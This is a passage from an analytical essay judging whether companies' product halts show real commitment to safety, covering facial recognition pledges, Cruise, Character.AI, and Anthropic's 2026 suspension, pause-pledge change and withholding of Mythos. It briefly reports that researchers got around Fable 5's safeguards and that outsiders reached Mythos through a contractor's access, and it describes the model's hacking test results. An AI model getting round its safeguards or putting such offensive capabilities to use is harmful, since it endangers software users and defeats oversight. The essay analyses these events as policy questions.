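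Smith's condition had still not been met five years after the pledge, because there was no national law on police use of facial recognition. Anybody could check whether Congress had acted, but Microsoft would presumably judge for itself whether a law was sufficiently "grounded in human rights", and it was also lobbying over what such laws should contain. In March 2020 Washington, its home state, passed a facial recognition law that Microsoft supported and the ACLU opposed as too weak. The state senator who sponsored it also worked for Microsoft. If Congress had copied that law, the company could have said its condition was met and started selling to the police.

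The pledge also did not cover foreign police, and it did not clearly cover federal agencies such as the one Microsoft had courted in 2017. Microsoft kept the pledge and tightened it in places, but it had only ever applied to buyers Microsoft was not selling to.

### Meta brings face recognition back

In the 2021 announcement, Pesenti had named some uses Meta still considered acceptable, including helping people get back into locked accounts and preventing fraud. In October 2024 Meta began testing both. It compared faces in suspicious advertisements with the profile pictures of celebrities, whose images scammers often steal, and it let locked-out users prove who they were with a video selfie. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison and not use it for anything else.

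In its 2021 announcement, Meta had more or less predicted this return, though it would have looked like a reversal to anyone who thought the company had abandoned facial recognition. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI quoted in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021), pointed out that Meta was deleting the templates but keeping DeepFace, the model behind them. With the model and its users' photographs, Meta could make new templates whenever it liked. The week of the announcement, a spokesman told the news site Recode that the commitment did not cover Meta's future virtual reality products.

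Smart glasses are a harder case. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag, which would let people wearing its glasses identify the people they look at. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), an internal memo from May 2025 proposed launching the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other matters. Meta replied that it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach.

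WIRED reported in June that the glasses' phone app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times, already contained parts of the system. Meta had begun adding them as early as January but had not switched the feature on. In SAN's *Meta adds facial recognition code for its smart glasses without telling anyone*, a security researcher says that little more was needed to make it work. Meta said that it was only exploring the idea, that "nothing has shipped to consumers", and that it was not building a central database of faces.

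Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) attributes the removal to public pressure. Outsiders could verify this halt unusually well, because anyone with the right skills can inspect an app on their own phone. But they could verify only that the code had left the app, and Meta was free to continue the work in its laboratories.

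Meta also had more reason to continue than in 2021. Its partner, the maker of Ray-Ban, sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025, and they made up 81.3% of all AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, according to figures in CNA's *Warby Parker bets on Google AI glasses for growth*. The same article describes a rival pair, made with Google, that will not recognise bystanders' faces. Google evidently thinks some customers will prefer this.

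Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reported that Meta had still not launched face recognition on its glasses by December 2026. By then Meta had more reasons to wait. Parents and children in Illinois and California had sued in September, alleging that Meta used their photographs without permission to develop the feature. PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026) reported that Meta called the claim meritless. A senior European official had also warned that some biometric features in glasses could be illegal.

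Meta's latest assurance was again narrow. In November it said that it neither offered nor was developing a way to identify strangers through its glasses, according to *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施*, an article in Hong Kong's am730. That statement does not rule out one version of Name Tag described in the February reports, which would have recognised only people the wearer already knew through a Meta service.

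Launching Name Tag would be hard to defend on one point. In 2021 Pesenti promised people transparency and control over whether software recognised them automatically, and a passer-by has no such control when someone else is wearing the glasses. Meta could argue that a launch would not break the 2021 promise, because Pesenti also praised facial recognition that runs on a person's own device, and Name Tag compares faces with templates stored on the wearer's phone.

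### What the wording ruled out

All four companies could argue that they had kept to their terms. The disputes arose because the public had understood the halts to be broader than they were. Anyone who read the terms closely in 2020 and 2021 would have predicted fairly well what the companies did later. IBM had left room for a system like the Home Office's, Amazon for uses of Rekognition that do not compare faces, and Meta for fraud detection.

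A company knows its own plans when it chooses the wording of a halt. A firm indifferent to safety would give up only products it did not expect to sell, and a phrase like "general purpose" lets it decide later what the halt covers. An exception is therefore some evidence of what the company wants to do next. But exceptions can also protect people, so they do not prove bad faith. Without Amazon's exception, organisations searching for missing children would have lost a useful tool.

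How a halt ends matters just as much. Amazon's one-year limit forced the company to make a second public decision on a known date, though critics treated the limit as the weakest term of the four. Once the moratorium became indefinite, Amazon had no such deadline and could end it whenever the public had stopped paying attention. Outsiders would learn more from a halt that the company must publicly renew every year than from one with no end date, even though the renewable halt sounds less serious.

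Later launches suggest that the halts had little effect on products outside their exact terms. In December 2025 Amazon's Ring introduced a feature that recognises familiar faces at the front door, which Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition did not cover. Ring did not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas, where state law restricts the collection of face scans. Meta had excluded the same two states when it began testing its fraud checks in 2024.

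## Halts under compulsion: Cruise, Character.AI and Claude Fable 5

The companies that stepped back from facial recognition chose what to stop selling, when, and how to word the announcement. Three other companies had much less choice. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, paused its service nationwide in 2023, two days after a regulator suspended its permits. Character.AI, a chatbot company popular with teenagers, barred children from its main product in 2025 as lawsuits and proposed laws mounted. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, within five hours of receiving a government order that it disputed.

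### Before, during and after compulsion

A company may halt a product before any authority demands it, while an authority is considering or threatening an order, or after an order binds it. A halt becomes weaker evidence of commitment to safety well before an order is issued, because a company that expects to be forced to stop gives up little by stopping first.

The payoff model can include this. Take its original figures again, with c at $400 million, b at $250 million and h at $200 million. Suppose also that a company gets b only if it stops before an order, and that q is the chance that an order will come if it doesn't. Waiting saves the company $400 million only if no order comes, so the expected cost of stopping early is (1 − q)c. An indifferent firm therefore stops early if

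b ≥ (1 − q)c

A committed firm also counts the harm it prevents, but only in the cases where no order would have prevented it. It stops early if

b + (1 − q)h ≥ (1 − q)c

The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Chance of an order (q) | Expected cost of stopping early | Indifferent firm's gain from stopping early | Committed firm's gain from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | −150 | +50 |
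| 25% | 300 | −50 | +100 |
| 50% | 200 | +50 | +150 |
| 90% | 40 | +210 | +230 |

Once the chance of an order to stop passes 37.5%, both types of firm stop early, so an observer can't tell them apart. After the order, refusing may lead to fines or prosecution, so almost any firm complies and an observer learns almost nothing about its values.

But a company under an order still makes some choices. It may have refused an earlier request to stop, it can stop more than the order covers, and it decides how much to tell the regulator.

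### Cruise in October 2023

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

At meetings on 3 October, Cruise staff showed city, state and federal officials a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. In its public statement, Cruise said only that the car had braked hard to reduce the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw that day ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

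The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 16 October the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, did not get the full video until 19 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust.

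The suspension applied only in California, so Cruise stopped its cars in cities such as Phoenix, Houston and Austin without an order. But those cars ran the same software, and NHTSA could act against them anywhere. A second accident might also have ended the company. The lost fares were trivial next to the $732 million GM had lost on Cruise in the previous three months. Cruise did lose time to its rival Waymo, but a firm indifferent to safety could easily have made the same decision.

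Before the suspension, Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for 24 days after its staff learned what had happened. When it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November, it estimated that a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet was driving a million miles a month, the chance of a repeat during those 24 days was between 1% and 8%. A firm committed to safety might have accepted that risk, particularly if it thought its cars were safer than human drivers overall. The recall also shows little about Cruise's values, because it only updated the software in cars that were already off the road.

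Investigators penalised Cruise mainly for omitting information. The Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, which GM had been losing on Cruise every six or seven hours, and did the company far less harm than losing its permits and the regulators' trust.

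Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers. That December, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM had spent over $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so this was by far the largest of the halts. GM didn't claim that safety was the reason, so observers shouldn't credit it with a safety decision.

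### Character.AI bars children from open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. It had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than 10% were under 18, so by its estimate the ban affected up to 2 million people. The estimate relied largely on self-reported ages, and some children presumably lied.

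No law required the ban, but Character.AI was under heavy legal and political pressure. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. More families sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. On 28 October, the day before the company's announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

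On 13 October, shortly before Character.AI's halt, California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to remind children regularly that they were talking to a machine, and vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many of these products away from children. Character.AI did more than the new law required. But the company acknowledged that regulators' questions and news reports had influenced its decision, so this is a clear example of a halt under compulsion.

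The ban's cost was probably modest. Character.AI expected annualized revenue of about $50 million by the end of 2025. If under-18s brought in a tenth of that, which seems high since few children have credit cards, the ban cost $5 million a year. The company also gave up some future adult customers, and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected to lose users. But one serious court defeat could have cost more than several years of the lost revenue. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle cases brought by families in several states.

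Character.AI's conduct in the year before the halt is more informative. The company responded to the first lawsuits with a separate model for teenagers, warnings and parental controls, but still let teenagers use open-ended chat. It may have believed these measures would work. But a firm that cared a lot about avoiding harm to children would have been more likely to suspend the feature while it found out whether they worked, so the delay counts somewhat against the company.

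To enforce the ban, Character.AI uses software that estimates age from information such as the characters a person chats with. Adults it misclassifies as children can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or, if necessary, an identity document. The US standards institute, NIST, reported in 2024 that the better programs for estimating age from photos of faces were wrong by about three years on average, which is enough to mistake many 16-year-olds for adults.

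There is little public evidence of how well Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors works. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026 for allegedly endangering children, but the allegations don't measure how many minors get past the ban. A journalist can pose as a teenager to test whether the software detects it, but this doesn't show how many real teenagers it misses. If it misses 20% of 2 million underage users, 400,000 children are still using open-ended chat. The company is in the best position to estimate this number, and publishing an audited estimate would be better evidence of its commitment to safety than the ban was.

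Under the ban, teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and in November Character.AI introduced interactive fiction for them. These features are probably safer than hours of private conversation, but they let the company keep some of its young audience.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations defending their systems, as it had done with an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

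Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. By 10 p.m. both models were offline for everybody.

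Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that he cited. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require licences where foreign military intelligence might obtain a product.

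Mayer Brown considered this use of the powers novel. The department had long advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. A customer sued to overturn the order, but the company faced prosecution that evening and could not realistically wait for a court to decide.

Anthropic also cut off American citizens, whom the order did not cover, saying it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. As with Cruise's pause outside California, this went beyond the order, but here too a firm indifferent to safety would have done the same, because serving a single foreign user could have broken the law.

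### What Anthropic refused before the order

Anthropic's most informative decision came earlier that day, when it could still choose whether to withdraw the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours trying to get the company to do so. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico report that Amodei joined three calls with officials and argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

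David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The accounts differ on how long the discussions lasted and how much the government explained, but they agree that before the order, officials wanted the model withdrawn and Anthropic left it running.

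Whether the refusal counts against Anthropic depends largely on how dangerous the flaw was. If halting would have prevented no harm, h was zero, and a committed firm had no more reason to stop than an indifferent one. Anthropic took this position in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), saying that several weaker models had found the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could reproduce it.

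Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but some of the models it tested were made by other companies, so outsiders with the report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

The government has defended its decision without publishing comparable evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

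There is still a case for a temporary withdrawal. Nobody in government could have checked Anthropic's tests in 90 minutes, and the company's confidence in its own safeguards was itself in dispute. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If that is true, a pause over the weekend might have been much less disruptive than the suspension that followed. But Anthropic said that every model on the market has such flaws, and withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people whenever someone reports one would be a drastic policy.

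Anthropic had been more accommodating when less was at stake. A few weeks earlier the government had asked it to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Whether or not a firm is committed to safety, it would give up one customer more readily than a flagship product, so Anthropic's quick compliance is weak evidence of its values.

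### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He lifted the rest on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost 19 days offline. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated wider access with the government.

Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the order, said the company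 had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

A firm indifferent to safety would also have accepted these terms to get its products back, so accepting them is weak evidence of good values. The terms may still help predict what Anthropic will do. Anthropic must keep providing the early access and staff it promised, and the government will notice if it stops. Anthropic also has reason to avoid another confrontation. It later warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

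The order also made other companies' halts harder to interpret. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the administration. OpenAI had received no order, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". q had therefore risen for every American developer, which made a voluntary restriction weaker evidence of commitment to safety.

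### Why candour may reveal more than the halt

Cruise had little choice about stopping in California after 24 October 2023, but on 3 October it could still choose what to tell officials. Telling them everything was likely to bring tighter restrictions that saying less might have avoided. Candour is therefore a costly signal that a company can still send when it can no longer choose whether to halt.

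Suppose telling a regulator about a defect would cost a company $50 million in restrictions. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the defect is exposed, which would cost it the same $50 million plus $100 million in penalties and lost trust. Keeping quiet therefore costs $30 million on average, so a firm indifferent to safety keeps quiet. A committed firm that values getting the defect fixed at $40 million tells the regulator, because doing so costs it a net $10 million. Keeping quiet would cost it an average of $22 million, even after allowing for the chance that exposure leads to a fix.

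If the chance of exposure is above one in three, the indifferent firm also discloses. Disclosure is therefore the strongest evidence of good character when the regulator would probably not have discovered what the company reported. Heavy penalties for concealment make reports more reliable, but they also make a truthful report weaker evidence of good character.

Cruise's silence is hard to interpret. Emergency crews had found the woman under the car, and another agency soon told the DMV about the dragging, so concealment was unlikely to work and a calculating firm would have told the DMV everything. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but had trouble with their internet connection. That explains the meetings better than it explains the false written report. Whether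 the cause was dishonesty or incompetence, a regulator had good reason to doubt Cruise's account of its next accident, and could not have learned this from the pause.

Anthropic's record of candour is mixed. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times before releasing Fable 5, and Anthropic said the government had helped test the safeguards. It also admitted at launch that no safeguard was perfect. But The Washington Post reported that after the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. The newspaper said this damaged officials' trust in the company before Fable 5 came out.

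Anthropic's public objections to the order aren't evidence that it lacked candour, because a company can disclose everything it knows and still disagree about what the facts mean. By describing its tests, Anthropic also gave its critics claims to check. But the objections reassured customers and investors about the product, so a firm indifferent to safety might have published them too.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reported. If companies expect that reporting a minor flaw will take a product off the market, fewer will report one. Those that still do will give better evidence of their values, but the government will know less about the dangers.

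## Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, then withholds Mythos, 2026

The government order of June 2026 left Anthropic almost no choice about taking its models offline. The company had much more freedom in two decisions earlier that year. On 24 February it dropped its safety policy's promise to pause if its models became too dangerous to handle. On 7 April it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, though no promise required it to.

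### What the original policy promised

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning cases where an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it passed half of a set of tests on surviving and copying itself without human help.

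Each level came with requirements for security and release. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more powerful models before it could meet those requirements. It would test a model after each fourfold increase in its effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better methods. It aimed for the tests to give warning while the model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

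If a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready, training had to stop while staff studied the result. If they decided the test had been too sensitive, they could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would restrict access to the model's weights and consider deleting them.

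Anthropic made all of these judgements itself. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, reported to the board every quarter, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who could appoint directors. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. A pause would have hurt future sales more than current ones, because customers would have kept their existing models.

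Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was adopting unilaterally. But the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, had a broader exception. As quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate.

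### What version 3.0 changed

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the level 3 protections it already had, but changed stronger security, meant to stop hostile governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation.

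Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay, but it can stop once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made it safe, it will delay until it matches them. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that "highly capable" is a very high bar, because a model must automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security.

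Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It will publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts have to review the reports only in certain cases. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The main one was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. Its test results were also ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It added that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could carry out some of the strictest security measures alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer (*The end of voluntary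 pauses*) that a company that stopped training while others went ahead would lose its credibility on risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy put staff under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because concluding that it had could trigger very expensive requirements or even a pause. Any promise to halt has this problem when the company itself decides whether the condition has been met.

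A week before the change, Amodei admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). The change came during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but a source cited in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the timing was unrelated.

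### Whether the pledge ever tied Anthropic's hands

Critics argue that a pledge the company could drop when it became hard to keep had never bound it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that you have not committed to pausing under some condition "if you can simply change the commitment any time". He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, one of them, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, and that he never claimed they would stay the same.

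Karnofsky partly concedes the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote more bluntly that "will not" commit would be more accurate than the new policy's "cannot" commit.

In Fearon's terms, a promise ties a company's hands only while breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose that abandoning the pledge would cost Anthropic $300 million in lost trust, and that a pause would cost it 5% of a year's revenue. Around the start of 2024, when its annualized revenue was roughly $100 million, a pause would have cost $5 million, so the pledge would have held easily. By February 2026 annualized revenue was about $14 billion, so a pause would have cost $700 million and the pledge would have failed.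 The figures for trust and for the pause are invented, but a promise that binds a growing company when it is made can stop binding the company before the promise is needed.

The policy seems to have influenced Anthropic when the cost of complying was reasonable, so the critics go too far if they mean that the pledge had no effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. But nobody saw whether the company would pause to comply with the policy.

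Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change openly. Williams and Freund prefer the open change to keeping the pledge and pausing, or to keeping it and then invoking the exception, which would have encouraged the company to understate its own contribution to the danger. They nevertheless thought a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious. thezvi also prefers honesty to quietly breaking the rules later, but says that people had relied on the promises. Still, dropping a promise in advance usually harms a company less than being caught breaking it, so a firm indifferent to safety might have been just as open.

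Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, an awkward coincidence that commenters on *joanv's Shortform* pointed out. Anthropic must have been drafting the policy for some time by then, but it would also have known for some time that Mythos was unusually capable. Outsiders can't tell whether the old policy would have stopped Mythos.

### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

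Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is extremely good at finding software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes thousands of serious flaws the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers with such a model would exploit flaws faster than software makers could repair them, so it gave defenders access first. Willison, an independent developer, thought this was necessary.

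The scheme, Project Glasswing, began with Anthropic and eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in free usage, according to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026). Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

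The Responsible Scaling Policy in force that April did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos. The first version had named cyberattacks as a misuse risk and required expert testing for them before the release of any level 3 model. The version before 3.0 listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 dropped even that, as Williams and Freund note. When Anthropic announced the model, it said the policy was not the reason for withholding it. The halt is therefore better evidence of what the company's leaders wanted at the time, because they weren't avoiding the embarrassment of a broken promise. But it is also a poor basis for prediction, because nobody can say what would lead Anthropic to do it again.

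Six days before the announcement, thezvi had promised to admit publicly to being wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that was significantly costly. Withholding Mythos may not meet that condition, because Anthropic kept training models and its staff kept using Mythos.

### What outside tests showed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos Preview that April. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

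These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, and they don't depend on the company's word. But the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

Evidence also came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and said that Mythos had helped it find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single release. But when the security company AISLE gave small, freely available models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found some of its best-known flaws, they spotted many of them too. Recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Still, the result suggests that a skilled attacker could already do some of what Anthropic feared.

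OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI found it about as good as Mythos at these tasks. It finished the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, too close to Mythos's three to show a difference. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, so its customers couldn't freely use everything AISI had tested. Even so, withholding Mythos could prevent less harm after that release.

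### A leak, an intrusion and a wider release

An unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, according to Tech Trenches. Bloomberg, which broke the story two weeks later, reported that members of a private online forum had got in by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's web address. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems.

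The intrusion is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a sincere company can have a careless contractor. It is more useful for estimating how much harm the restriction prevented. Every organisation that Anthropic added gave an intruder more accounts to try. The public learned of the breach from a journalist.

According to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class safely. It began offering such models on 9 June, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, passed risky requests to a weaker model, according to mythos.one. Anthropic has sold models of this class ever since, except for almost three weeks when a government order took both offline. In October it replaced the partner scheme with three levels of access, for which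 qualified security professionals can apply (Anthropic, 2026).

So the restriction ended roughly as Anthropic had said it would, with new safeguards in place. A company that no longer cared about the danger could have released the old model.

### What the delay cost

In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. The dates are roughly right, since internal use began on 24 February and the public release came 15 weeks later, on 9 June. But the 15 weeks overstate the delay, because no company releases a model on the day its staff start using it. If Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to launch on 7 April, the delay was nine weeks.

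The size of the lead is harder to establish. *Anthropic's Mythos Model* (bayesiansapien, 2026) reports that Mythos beat Claude Opus 4.7 on all 11 benchmarks with available scores, but Opus 4.7 is also an Anthropic model, so this doesn't show how far behind competitors were. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests in its title that Mythos was about six months ahead of the earlier trend, but warns that the numbers are extremely uncertain. Anthropic attributed the jump to its researchers and kept the details secret, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, so outsiders can't judge how quickly other companies would have found the same method.

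AISI's results suggest a shorter lead, at least in hacking. OpenAI was selling a comparable model two months after Anthropic began using Mythos, and must have had it internally before that. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible if it means a lead of two or three months across all tasks, but doubtful if it means a longer one. Anthropic also gave up a lead only in products, since it kept using Mythos in its own research throughout.

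Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion in April, or $577 million a week. As a very rough estimate, if selling Mythos openly would have raised revenue by 10%, a nine-week delay cost about $520 million in sales. If half of that would have been profit, Anthropic lost $260 million. It also gave its partners usage credits that it valued at $100 million, though providing them cost it less than that. But if all of Anthropic's chips were already in use, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else, and the loss could have been close to zero.

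The possible benefits are of similar size. Anthropic raised $65 billion that spring at a valuation of $965 billion. Releasing its best model would also have drawn plenty of attention, but if withholding Mythos drew enough extra attention to raise the price of the new shares by 0.4%, existing shareholders gained about $260 million, which would cover the lost profit. There was also a political benefit. According to bayesiansapien, the government's interest in the model's hacking ability helped get Amodei into the White House during his company's dispute with the Pentagon.

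A firm indifferent to safety would also have had to consider the risk that criminals would use its new model to shut down a hospital. Lawsuits might have cost it far more than nine weeks of extra sales would have earned, and the government might have intervened.

### Was it marketing?

The best-known criticism of Anthropic is that its warnings advertise its products. Sam Altman accused the company in April of marketing through fear, though OpenAI restricted its own specialised cybersecurity models to vetted users that month. *Mythical monster* (2026) points out that Amodei was OpenAI's research director when OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models have since been released without disaster.

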